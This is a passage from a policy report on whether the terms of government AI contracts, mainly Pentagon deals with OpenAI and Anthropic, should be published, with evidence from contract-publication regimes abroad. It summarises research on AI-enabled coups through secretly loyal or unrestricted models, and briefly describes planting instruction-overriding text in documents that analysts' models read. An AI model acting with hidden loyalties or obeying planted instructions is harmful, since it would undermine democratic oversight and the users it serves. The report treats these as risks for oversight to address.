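The governments had little reason to hide the British and Australian memoranda with Anthropic, which contain no prices or details of a model's safeguards that a rival or attacker could use. Both sides also benefit from the announcement, since ministers can point to interest from a leading AI company and the company gains standing with a possible customer. Because of the clauses on procurement, publication does not weaken either side's position in a later negotiation.

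The same features mean that readers can't learn from the memoranda how officials may use the models. Neither memorandum gives an official the right to run a model for a particular task, so the parties had no need to forbid surveillance or require human review. Those terms belong in any contracts that follow.

The 2024 US testing memoranda stayed unpublished even though they were non-binding. They concern unreleased models, so NIST and the companies have more to protect, and outsiders would probably learn more about access from their text than from the British and Australian memoranda.

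## What could outsiders check if contract terms were public?

Published terms would let outsiders check what a company has promised, who may use its model and how much the government has agreed to pay. They would not show how officials use the model. The most far-reaching argument for publishing them is that secret access to very capable AI could help a few people abuse or seize power.

### Could secret access help someone seize power?

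Anyone who wants to take over a state has so far needed many helpers, and helpers can refuse. Soldiers often decline to take part in coups. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies.

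They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. A developer could build AI systems with a hidden loyalty to one person. Or a few executives or officials could get exclusive access to models that are extremely good at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Government contracts matter most for exclusive access, because they set out who gets which model and with what safeguards.

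Applied to contracts, the argument needs four steps:

1. AI models can do work that now takes large numbers of skilled people.
2. A few officials or executives get a version that others cannot use and that does not refuse harmful requests.
3. The people who could stop them do not find out in time.
4. Publishing the contract terms would alert some of those people early enough to matter.

The paper is about models that outperform top human experts, which it described in April 2025 as "far beyond" the AI of the time. It estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run millions or billions of copies of such a model. AI has since come closer to that level in hacking. The Intercept notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. A coup takes much more than hacking, but lesser abuses need less capable AI. The paper warns that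 AI loyal to a head of state could help with surveillance, censorship and the targeting of political opponents, even if it had no role in the military.

The known agreements are weak evidence of dangerous access. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", and government testers receive some models with reduced safeguards, but both have ordinary explanations. A conspirator would also have trouble hiding on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, which more than 1.3 million staff have used and administrators can monitor. A model that only one office can use, with no outside monitoring, would be more worrying even if it refused more requests.

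The "any lawful use" standard also leaves open a question that Davidson and colleagues ask: what should an AI system do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal? The system may also lack the context to judge, or someone may feed it false information. If the contract sets no limits beyond the law, the government's own lawyers will largely determine the answer.

The step about publication is the easiest to doubt, because officials planning a coup could ignore the contract or hide the important terms in a classified modification. A company's executives could also misuse their own models without any government contract. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many protections. They reply that some protections are hard for one side to remove alone, such as terms of service that a company enforces through technical controls, and that leaders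 may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. By this reasoning, publication would make opportunities to seize power quietly rarer, though it could not stop someone willing to break the rules openly.

The paper doesn't say how many leaders would want to seize power. It also doesn't assume that one company is far ahead of the rest, although it describes the risk as much higher in that case. Davidson discussed the argument further in a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

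Published contracts would also let people who distrust the companies check how much influence a company had kept over the use of its AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that private corporations now make decisions in warfare that should be the state's responsibility, including what limits to place on a military's use of AI.

### What would each term tell outsiders?

#### Usage clause

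Outsiders could check whether the usage clause forbids anything the law allows or only repeats the law. Congress, civil liberties groups and the company's own employees have reason to care which it does.

A clause is easier to check when it names specific functions. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI's role in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest was to translate voice commands, and that it excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. An engineer could compare a finished system with that list, but testing it for "appropriate levels of human judgment" would be much harder. Even with a precise list, the two sides could disagree about where target selection begins.

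#### Model version and safeguards

Researchers publish many safety tests of public models, but they can't tell whether the results apply to government use without knowing which version the government uses. OpenAI offers custom national security models "on a limited basis", so a test of ordinary ChatGPT may be a poor guide to what a military analyst sees.

Some doubt would remain even if the contract named the model version, because further training or a change to the filters could alter the model's behavior without changing its name.

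#### Permitted users and networks

These terms would help Congress decide which committee should ask questions. The intelligence committees oversee agencies such as the NSA, while the armed services committees oversee most of the Pentagon. The terms would also show whether a model with few safeguards is available to a whole department or only to one office. Outsiders still could not tell from the terms whether an authorised unit was running tasks for an unauthorised one.

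#### Monitoring and audit rights

An outsider could learn who keeps records of how the model is used, who may read them and what happens when a filter detects a forbidden request. This would help investors and the company's board judge whether the company could notice a breach.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, says providers that host their own services can track how people use their models without compromising privacy. That may not be true on a classified network, where Anthropic says it can't see the Pentagon's prompts. A right to audit is useful only if someone exercises it, and outsiders can't tell from the contract whether anyone does.

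#### Termination

From a published termination clause, outsiders could check whether a company can withdraw its model after a breach and how much notice it must give. Military commanders need to know this as much as the company's critics do, because a sudden withdrawal could disrupt an operation. Outsiders still couldn't tell from the clause whether the company would risk a valuable relationship by using it, or whether the government could force the company to keep supplying the model.

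#### Price and obligated amount

Taxpayers and competing companies could use the price to judge whether the government got a good deal, and the obligated amount to judge how serious the project is. Existing spending databases are a poor substitute. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that other transaction agreements do not have to appear on USAspending.gov. In February 2026, the main federal database for these agreements began redirecting visitors to a site that requires an account.

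The data also contains errors. Poulson found two fake $1 subcontracts for OpenAI that a security researcher had inserted to expose a weakness in the system. HigherGov's record of OpenAI's 2025 agreement lists Las Vegas as the place of performance, but its description places the work mainly in the Washington area. Outsiders could use the signed agreement to correct such errors, but it would not include payments under other agreements.

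#### Modifications

Anyone who reads a contract needs to know whether its terms are still in force. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would need new or amended terms to supply classified networks, according to Axios. It signed them eight days later, so a copy of the 2025 agreement would have been out of date and missing the terms for classified networks.

Contract modifications are numbered, so if even a bare list of them were published, readers could see that one was missing and request it under FOIA. The list would not show whether the missing modification changed an important restriction or only an end date.

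### An audit of five public claims

The companies, officials and the press have made claims about these deals that sound easy to check. Each verdict in the table is based on the evidence that was public in late 2026.

| Claim | Documents needed | What is public | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract forbids mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Full signed agreement and modifications, including definitions | Eight sentences that OpenAI posted; a redacted February version | Overstated, because the published bans have conditions |
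| OpenAI supplies no model with weakened safeguards | Final P00003, the text of the Mission Models task and test results | OpenAI's denial; a disputed text; a heading with its text redacted | Unverified |
| OpenAI's 2025 deal is "worth $200 million" | Funding modifications and payment records | Award notice and award data | Misleading, because $200 million is the ceiling |
| The Pentagon offered all companies the same terms | Every signed agreement and the drafts exchanged before it | OpenAI's request for equal terms; press reports; Anthropic's drafts in court records | No good evidence for it |
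| The Pentagon's intelligence agencies may not use OpenAI's services | The Pentagon's written assurance, or a clause that contains it | OpenAI's summary | Unverified, and narrower than it may sound |

#### The bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons

The sentences OpenAI posted forbid directing autonomous weapons only where an existing rule requires human control, and forbid domestic surveillance only if it is intentional. The claim of a flat ban would be true if the agreement had an unconditional clause elsewhere, but that is unlikely because OpenAI had a strong reason to post such a clause in March, when critics were pointing out the gaps.

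Asked whether the deal would let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, OpenAI answered that it was "confident that this cannot happen". It based this confidence on the contract, its technical safeguards, its staff and existing law. Outsiders with the full text could therefore check which uses the contract forbids, but not whether those uses are impossible.

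#### Weakened safeguards

OpenAI wrote that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained models", and that it was still unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. Depending on which safeguards it counts as "key", OpenAI could have kept its word and still supplied a safety-trained model that refuses much less than ChatGPT.

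The final P00003 would show whether OpenAI accepted the wording on minimal refusal rates. But the best test would be to give the Mission Models and the public version of ChatGPT the same requests and compare what each refuses. The requests would need to include both ordinary military questions and clearly forbidden ones, because a drop in refusals is only worrying for the forbidden ones. No such results are public.

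OpenAI also wrote that other AI companies had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" in national security work, but it did not name them. Outsiders would need the same documents and tests from its competitors to check that accusation.

#### The $200 million

The loose wording began with the Department of War, whose notice gave the agreement "a value of $200,000,000". OpenAI's announcement correctly called that sum a ceiling. The department obligated about 1% of it at the time of award.

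Such a small first commitment is not unusual, so the low figure for OpenAI was not a sign that the Pentagon had lost interest. The same day's notice lists an Air Force contract for aircraft electronics worth up to $2.18 billion, of which the government initially committed about $8.8 million, or 0.4%. The Navy committed nothing at first on a research contract worth up to $467 million.

More than nine months later, though, the recorded sum had not grown, and HigherGov listed the award as fully funded. By recorded sum, the award was smaller than OpenAI's $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command, which HigherGov lists as fully obligated from the start. Only payment records, or modifications that add money, would show whether the government ever committed or paid the award's larger sum.

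#### The same terms for everyone

OpenAI's published statement is weaker than the claim. The company wrote that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies, but did not say whether the Pentagon agreed.

The evidence suggests that the final terms differ between companies. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one of the companies in the May 2026 announcement, which it does not name, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. Google would reportedly have to help adjust its filters, while OpenAI says it controls its own. These accounts are not strong proof because they come from unnamed sources or the companies themselves, but no public evidence suggests that the terms are the same.

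Signed contracts would show what each company accepted. Readers would also need the drafts to learn what the Pentagon offered, and only Anthropic's are public. On 4 March, two days after OpenAI posted its new surveillance wording, the Pentagon was still exchanging contract language with Anthropic. Comparing that language with OpenAI's would show whether the Pentagon had offered Anthropic the same wording. Warren asked the Pentagon a similar question about all eight companies named in the May announcement.

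#### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

OpenAI said it had been assured that its services would not be used by "Department of War intelligence agencies like the NSA". Read literally, the assurance does not cover the CIA, which is outside the department, and it applies to only one company and one agreement. Poulson reports that Anthropic has worked with the CIA since at least late 2023.

The record of OpenAI's agreement with Cyber Command, which has shared its head with the NSA, describes the agreement in three words. Outsiders can't tell from it whether NSA staff attended the training or which models the training involved. The Pentagon's written assurance would help if it named the excluded agencies and covered people who work for both organisations.

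### Why the contract alone cannot show use

In her July 2026 letter, Warren asked separately about what the contract allows officials to do and what they actually do. She requested the full terms, and also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI at any stage of selecting targets and whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans. The Pentagon could release the full terms without answering either question.

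Actual use can differ from a contract's terms. Officials may never use a permission that looks alarming on paper, and a user may do something the contract forbids. Harm can also come from a permitted use. The Emirates 24/7 report quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that much of modern warfare consists of people in command centres making complicated decisions about fast-moving situations. An officer there who trusts a mistaken AI summary could cause a disaster without breaking any usage restriction.

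#### Secret interpretations of the law

If a contract allows "any lawful use", people who read its full text can tell what it permits only as far as they know what the law permits. Government lawyers may have a secret legal opinion that allows more than an ordinary reader would expect.

Surveillance law has been interpreted in secret before. For years, a secret court accepted that almost all Americans' phone records could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations, which allowed the NSA to collect them in bulk. The text of the statute was public, but people learned of this interpretation only from a leak in 2013. The Defense Intelligence Agency similarly relied on an internal legal approval to buy phone location data.

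A reader would therefore need the legal opinions that the Pentagon relies on, or at least a public statement of its position on specific uses. For example, the Pentagon could say, without revealing any capability or target, whether it considers AI analysis of purchased location data to be domestic surveillance.

#### Misleading extracts

An accurate extract from a contract can still mislead, because a ban on one page may have an exception on another, and the contract may define an ordinary word such as "surveillance" narrowly. A company that chooses which sentences to post has an incentive to leave out the least flattering ones.

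Readers need at least four other parts of an agreement to interpret a usage restriction: the definitions, the exceptions, the rule on which document prevails in a conflict, and the list of modifications. An extract without them shows the restriction's wording, but not how much it restricts. A similar problem arose with P00003, whose text is disputed, because the Pentagon released a passage that neither party now accepts as final.

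### Other evidence that could close the gaps

#### Usage records

Logs of prompts and answers are the most direct evidence of how a model is used. Publishing full logs from a classified network would expose military plans and personal information. Totals, such as the number of requests a filter blocked in each category, would be less sensitive.

OpenAI already publishes how many government requests for user data it receives and how many it complies with. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that in the second half of 2025 it received 75 requests for the content of users' data and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received 224 requests for other user data and complied with 146. A sudden change in similar figures for blocked military requests could prompt an investigation, though the figures would not prove that the filters caught everything.

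Civilian agencies' annual inventories of AI uses offer a partial record. FedScoop found that most of the roughly 40 agencies in a recent publication had reported more uses than the year before, though most uses were still in pilots or earlier stages. Agencies varied widely in how they disclosed "high-impact" uses, which require extra safeguards. A Brookings Institution researcher told FedScoop that the increase probably reflected both better reporting and real growth. The inventories are therefore a weak measure of how much AI an agency uses, though they can point to uses worth investigating.

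#### Inspectors general

An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a US agency, can read classified logs, interview staff, and check whether their actions matched the contract. The resulting report is the best evidence on whether officials followed the rules. But an investigation can take years, and the public version of the report may leave out the most important findings. The Secretary of Defense can also block some Pentagon investigations on national security grounds, though the inspector general must then inform Congress.

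#### Court cases

Lawsuits can force the government to produce records and explain how it interprets a clause. The Anthropic case revealed more about monitoring and negotiations than any announcement had. But a plaintiff must have standing to sue. A company can point to a lost contract, but people under secret surveillance usually cannot prove they were watched. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law on this ground in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013).

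Litigation is therefore better at exposing disputes between the government and a company than harm to someone who never learns of it.

#### Whistleblowers

Employees may notice what a log does not record, such as an officer's real purpose or an instruction to use another unit's account. Someone with a security clearance usually can't publish what they have seen, but can report it to an inspector general or the relevant committee in Congress. One person's report may be incomplete or mistaken, so investigators would want supporting documents.

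As agencies automate more work, there could be fewer human witnesses for outsiders to rely on. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could develop weapons without the human workers who might otherwise raise the alarm. Contract terms that preserve logs and give outside reviewers access to them would then matter more.

### How do transparency indexes treat government use?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known ranking of AI companies' openness, barely covers government contracts. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. One of these, "Government use", covers whether a company discloses the five largest government contracts for its main model.

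The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made several others stricter. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. xAI scored 14, which tied it for last place. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both appear in the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement, declined to take part.

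Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies willing to submit their own reports fell from 74% to 30% in a year. Wan and colleagues had to compile the information on Anthropic and xAI themselves. They also found that the use of models and its effects were among the subjects on which companies across the industry disclosed least.

These totals are a poor guide to how open companies are about government deals. Government use is worth only one point, so disclosing every contract or none would barely change a company's total. The index also covers each company's main public model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 4, not special government versions. It came out before the 2026 agreements for classified networks.

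The indicator calls for a list of contracts, so a company could meet it without publishing any usage restrictions. It might not even need to publish the list, because if a contract forbids disclosure, the researchers generally award the point to a company that clearly explains this. The rule is fair to companies that cannot disclose more, but it means a company might earn the point for government use while its contracts stay secret.

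## How strong are the reasons for keeping the terms secret?

The case for secrecy is strong for technical details, such as network designs and the thresholds that trigger an alert, but weak for general usage restrictions, total prices and termination rights. OpenAI's decision to post some of its contract language in 2026 does not appear to have caused any documented harm. Evidence from countries that routinely publish contracts, mostly for ordinary purchases, suggests that publication can increase competition and press scrutiny. The results are uneven, however, and one European study found that more contracts needed costly changes.

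### What could an adversary learn?

A foreign intelligence service could make good use of some terms. If it knew exactly which model US analysts used, it could practise on the commercial version until it found text that made the model ignore its instructions, then plant that text in documents the analysts were likely to collect. A network diagram would help it choose where to attack. A disloyal employee who knew the monitoring thresholds would know how much misuse would go unnoticed. The military's test data could reveal which missions it was preparing for.

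Details that look harmless on their own can also reveal sensitive information when combined, which government lawyers call the mosaic argument. The name of a military headquarters, the date of a contract modification and a new training task might together point to a planned operation.

Secrecy is harder to justify for usage restrictions. The best argument for it is that an enemy who knows a person must approve every strike could try to attack faster than people can respond. Militaries keep some of their rules on the use of force secret for similar reasons. But the Pentagon already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, and a general ban reveals much less than a rule for one weapon or region. A foreign enemy would gain even less from learning that the Pentagon may not use a model to spy on Americans.

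| Term | Best reason to withhold it | Could it help an adversary? |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | Shows where to attack | Yes |
| Monitoring thresholds and filter settings | Show how to avoid detection | Yes |
| Mission data and military test sets | Reveal plans and weaknesses | Yes |
| Exact model version | Lets an attacker practise on a similar model | Yes, but the model family alone reveals less |
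| Units using the model | Could point to an operation | Sometimes; naming a whole department is usually harmless |
| Usage restrictions | An enemy could exploit a known limit | Mainly if they concern a particular weapon or operation |
| Total price | Hints at the size of a programme | Probably not, if the deal is already public |
| Termination rights | An enemy could plan for a gap in supply | Hard to see how, without knowing that a withdrawal was coming |

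Some fairly sensitive information about safeguards is already public. The August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Claude Gov's monitoring system scores prompts but cannot block them. Someone planning to misuse the model would find that more useful than knowing most of the usage restrictions. The order does not give the score that would cause concern, so a document can describe what a monitoring system can do without publishing its settings.

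Secrecy about safeguards can also worry the government customer. According to Lawfare, the government justified its actions against Anthropic partly by citing a concern that undisclosed guardrails could endanger troops and civilians. Addressing that concern would require disclosing the guardrails to the Pentagon, but not to the public.

Agencies do not always explain why they need to withhold so much. In 2024 a federal judge found that the Pentagon had not adequately justified using an exemption for critical infrastructure to withhold 5,000 pages about its use of AI, according to Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says*. The judge did not order the pages released, and the Pentagon could try again to justify withholding them. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes records the Air Force released about a generative AI company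 that had received more than $100,000 from the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Air Force had redacted entire pages, so readers could not learn what the company had done for the money.

### Trade secrets and prices

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping parts of an agreement from competitors. A statement of work might describe an unreleased product or a new way to adapt a model to classified documents. Detailed prices are sensitive too, because a competitor could undercut them and other large customers could demand the same discount. The government also benefits from some confidentiality, since companies may share less about their technology if they expect rivals to read it.

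These arguments are weaker for keeping the total price secret. The Pentagon already publishes the ceiling and obligated amount of many awards, and GSA publishes the percentage discounts that OpenAI and Anthropic give civilian agencies. If a deal combines software, training and engineers' time, a competitor could not work out the price of each from the total.

Usage restrictions are unlikely to be trade secrets, because a company loses little if a competitor copies them. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every other AI company. Safety methods deserve more protection, but a company can disclose that it controls its safety classifiers without explaining how they work. OpenAI did this when it wrote that it would run and update its classifiers itself.

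### Bargaining with other suppliers

If the Pentagon publishes a concession it made to one company, the next company can ask for the same. Patrucco and Dimand describe more generally how the side with more information, typically the government, can use it to its advantage. They treat this as a reason for transparency, but a government negotiating on behalf of taxpayers might reasonably want to keep that advantage.

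The concern is most serious for drafts and internal price limits, which show how much further each side might have gone, while signed terms show only what they agreed to. The Pentagon had already made its general position on usage restrictions public in January 2026, when Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause for all AI contracts. Secrecy could still hide any exceptions it granted, but companies would then negotiate limits on surveillance and weapons without knowing what the government had already accepted in other contracts.

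Suppliers may be better informed about prices than agencies, because they know what their services cost to run and what other customers pay. Publishing prices could help agencies negotiate. In GSA's first OneGov offers, OpenAI and Anthropic's public $1 prices did not stop Google and xAI from later charging less, though the sums were too small to reveal much about normal competition. At commercial prices the effect might differ, since a few dominant companies may find it easier to avoid a price war if they can see each other's prices.

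### Would companies refuse government work?

A frontier AI company can afford to lose a small government contract. The roughly $2 million that the Pentagon initially committed to each of the four companies in 2025 is tiny compared with their commercial sales. Publishing the terms could cost a company more than that if customers or employees objected to them.

Such objections are a real possibility. Protesters displayed mock killer robots in front of the US Capitol on 6 March 2026 to oppose OpenAI's Pentagon deal, according to a photo caption in The Intercept. A week later, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A company may prefer that its staff never read the terms, but that is a poor reason for the government to hide them, because the staff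 would be objecting to the deal itself.

No frontier AI company appears to have turned down a government deal because the terms would become public. OpenAI voluntarily posted some of its terms, and Anthropic signed memoranda that Britain and Australia published in full. But OpenAI chose which terms to post, and the memoranda are not binding, so these examples do not show whether a company would accept publication of a complete military contract.

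Ukraine's experience is weak evidence that publishing purchasing data doesn't drive suppliers away. Its Prozorro purchasing system, which publishes standardised data on tenders, was part of a wider reform that began in 2015. The number of companies supplying the government rose by 45%, according to the Open Contracting Partnership, which campaigns for greater openness. Publication may not have caused the whole increase, because the reform also changed how companies bid. Ukraine also had many potential suppliers for most purchases, whereas few companies can provide a frontier AI model.

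There is better evidence that unpredictable treatment discourages companies. Trade associations told the California court that the action against Anthropic had left their members with "a compliance crisis" and a fear that the government could do the same to them. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Published terms could reduce this uncertainty by showing companies what the Pentagon had accepted from others.

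### Could companies use public terms to campaign against a customer?

A buyer can reasonably want some privacy during talks. If every proposal might end up in a newspaper, officials may stop making candid ones, and a company might prefer a popular public stand to a workable compromise. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic is the clearest example of this concern. Emil Michael wrote in the memorandum supporting the designation that Anthropic had used good-faith negotiations for its own public relations and become "increasingly hostile" through the press.

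But keeping the contract terms secret did not prevent that campaign, and the government took part in it too. Hegseth said publicly that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and in emails in the court record, both Michael and Amodei complained about the "noise". Much of the press coverage relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. Readers could have judged both sides' statements better if they had seen the proposed clauses.

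Selective disclosure also helps companies promote themselves. When OpenAI posted its extracts, it claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. Outsiders could not check the comparison with Anthropic's agreement without both complete contracts. Publishing the final agreements would make such claims easier to test, and negotiators could still keep their drafts private.

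The courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's public statements had led to its exclusion. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that they had, and rejected the government's argument that speech connected with contract negotiations has no constitutional protection. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the case is a weaker argument for secrecy.

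### Did OpenAI's posting cause harm?

OpenAI's post comes closest to a natural test of these concerns. It first disclosed six sentences of contract language and outlined the company's technical safeguards. Critics quickly found gaps in the surveillance clause, and two days later OpenAI added two stronger sentences. This embarrassed OpenAI but also improved the published limits.

There is no sign that the posting damaged OpenAI's relationship with the Pentagon. OpenAI was among the companies in the May announcement on classified networks, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its GenAI.mil portal in August. The posting did not obviously weaken the Pentagon's bargaining position either. About two months later, Google reportedly agreed to a deal that let the Pentagon request changes to Google's safety filters, a concession OpenAI says it did not make.

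Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have publicly reported that an adversary exploited the text OpenAI posted or that a competitor gained a trade secret from it. This is only moderate evidence that posting the text was safe, because a foreign intelligence service would hide any advantage it gained and the Pentagon might classify its damage assessment. OpenAI also chose what to post, and presumably avoided the most sensitive terms. The lack of reported harm is therefore useful evidence about disclosing general usage restrictions, but not about disclosing monitoring thresholds or network designs.

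The article in The Intercept reports no claim that the FOIA release of the disputed wording on "minimal refusal rates" endangered security. But if the document was only a draft, as OpenAI maintains, releasing it was an error that led readers to associate the company with a term it had rejected. The Pentagon could reduce the risk of such confusion by publishing the signed agreement, and it would not need to publish the drafts.

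### What happened where governments published contracts?

#### Slovakia

Slovakia has one of the most extensive publication rules. Since January 2011, its public contracts have been valid only if published online, according to Clare, Sangokoya and colleagues (2016), in *Open Contracting and Procurement in Slovakia*. Ministries and other central bodies publish in a central register, while other public bodies can use their own websites or an official bulletin.

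According to Open Society Foundations, the rule generally requires publishing the full text of contracts of any value, with exceptions for personal data and business strategies. Almost half of the published contracts have a nominal value because they are amendments, framework agreements or barter deals. A minimum value would therefore exclude many of the amendments that matter most in AI agreements.

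Slovakia's central authorities published more than 780,000 contracts between 2011 and 2014, and its municipalities published over a million more, according to the Center for Global Development's *Learning from Slovakia's Experience of Contract Publication* (2015). Open Society Foundations reports an average of 54,000 visits a month to the central register. If visits were similar throughout those four years, there were about three for each new central contract. Most contracts probably had few readers, but one journalist can be enough to expose a bad deal. For example, the Open Government Partnership cites a Slovak press report about hospitals paying up to twice the normal price for the contrast agents used in medical scans.

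Mainstream media coverage of procurement rose by about 25% after the rule began, probably in part because the rule gave reporters documents they could use. The share of tenders with a single bidder also fell, from over half to less than a third, according to Open Society Foundations, which supports greater transparency. The rule's effect on competition is less certain, because other things were changing too.

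*Measuring the benefits of open contracting* (2021), from the Government Transparency Institute, studied reforms in Mexico, Paraguay and Slovakia, using statistical matching to compare similar contracts, regressions to account for other differences, and interviews. In Slovakia, it found that the share of single-bidder contracts fell by 19 percentage points and that contracts received an average of two more bids. But interviewees linked at least part of the change to new staff, other regulations and a broader shift in contracting norms.

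The other results were mixed. In one of the other two countries, competition fell slightly and new companies won a smaller share of contracts, while bidders got eight more days to prepare. Hivos, the development organisation that published the study, reported no large, statistically significant effect that was consistent across the three countries.

Slovakia's rule also creates a legal risk, because a contract takes effect only if the public body publishes it properly. vLex's *Publication Duty Endangering The Validity Of Contracts* notes that this raised many practical questions. A mistake could delay a hospital's supplies or leave a military unit without software it needs. This risk would not arise if a government had to publish contracts after signing them but their validity did not depend on publication.

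#### European open data

*The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement* (Duguay, Rauter and Samuels, 2023) found both benefits and drawbacks after the EU made its past procurement notices easier to download and analyse. The change came in July 2015, according to Sanchez-Graells's *Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes*. Duguay, Rauter and Samuels compared contracts above the EU's size thresholds, which the data covered, with contracts below them. If both groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways, the difference in how they changed measures the data's effect.

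After the change, officials became more likely to award the larger contracts through open bidding. Duguay and colleagues found evidence for two explanations: journalists and campaign groups could scrutinise purchases more closely, and national regulators could learn from the data.

The same contracts also became more likely to need costly modifications. Open bidding made it harder for officials to choose a supplier they privately knew to be reliable. A 2019 version of the study found that the problems were greater for complex projects, new suppliers and contracts awarded on price alone (abstract reproduced in Acquisition Talk, *Can open data improve procurement outcomes?*, 2020).

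Opendatasoft, which sells software for publishing data, gives effect sizes from a 2019 study that appears to be the same working paper:

- 12% more bids per tender
- 8% lower prices
- an 8.7-percentage-point increase in new suppliers' likelihood of success
- a 2.9-percentage-point increase in contracts with delays or later price rises

These figures come from a second-hand account of the earlier version, and the abstract of the 2023 article does not repeat the finding on prices. The initial saving also excludes the cost of later changes, so it may overstate how much governments saved overall.

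The quality of the underlying data is another concern. *Can We Trust Open Government Data in Public Procurement?* examined records from the same EU database from November 2023 to January 2025 and found significant accuracy problems. Publishing procurement data therefore does not make it reliable, although these records are from well after the 2015 change and so do not show that the earlier results are wrong.

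#### The United Kingdom

The UK requires public authorities to publish a wide range of contract information, with exceptions for sensitive information. Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, an authority that expects to spend more than £100 million in the coming year must publish notices about planned contracts worth over £2 million. Authorities must also publish a copy of each contract over £5 million, usually within 90 days, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Since 1 April 2026 they have also had to publish information on payments above £30,000 under covered contracts, as CMS's *Updates* (2026) explains. These records can show what an authority planned to buy, what it agreed to and what it paid.

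Section 94 of the Act lets an authority withhold information if this is necessary to protect national security, or if the information is commercially sensitive and there is an overriding public interest in withholding it. An authority can therefore black out a network diagram and still publish the rest of the contract. However, the Act also exempts some contracts entirely on national security grounds, and the public may learn very little about them.

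The UK Civil Service's *Procurement Act 2023* guidance gives two reasons for treating defence purchases differently. Some openness rules are impractical when the market has few suppliers, and others could endanger national interests, such as a secure supply of critical equipment. Both reasons could apply to frontier AI. But the first mainly concerns how an authority chooses a supplier, so it does not explain why the authority should keep usage restrictions secret after signing the contract.

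The UK's publication duties are too recent to provide good evidence of long-term effects. The main parts of the Act took effect in February 2025, and the payment rule has applied for less than a year.

### How far does this evidence apply to classified AI services?

The evidence applies best to civilian AI purchases, where several companies can supply a similar chatbot. Publishing more of these agreements could help competitors bid and journalists notice high prices. It could also lead to some of the costly changes Duguay and colleagues found, especially if an agency switched to open bidding for a complex system.

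That result applies less well to a classified agreement with one of a few companies. Publishing the signed terms would not by itself force the Pentagon to hold an open competition, so it would not necessarily lead to the lower prices or the later problems. The European study also examined easier access to notices that were already public, not the first publication of secret contract clauses.

None of these studies measured whether foreign intelligence services learned anything useful from published contracts, or whether publication made officials follow usage restrictions more closely, and evidence about hospital supplies can't show either. For classified AI contracts, a decision to withhold a term has to rest mainly on what that term would reveal.

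The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that military AI has faced too little outside scrutiny while industry leaders gain influence over how the government buys, tests and oversees it. Secrecy worsens this problem most when it covers usage restrictions, because they determine what officials may do with a model. The harm from publishing these restrictions in general form is also among the hardest to identify.

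## Which disclosure rules have been proposed, and what would they publish?

None of the main bills on military AI introduced in 2026 clearly requires the Pentagon to publish the text of an AI agreement. Most would require companies to report security problems to the Pentagon, which would sometimes have to pass a summary to Congress. One section of the Senate's defence bill would give the public better data on prices and dates. Usage restrictions would become public mainly if Congress wrote them into law or the companies chose to publish them.

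### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, put forward the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October 2026. It would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The companies would have to report:

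- their security policies and practices
- who has access to their models' weights and training
- suspected thefts, sabotage and other serious incidents
- past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked

Each company would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour.

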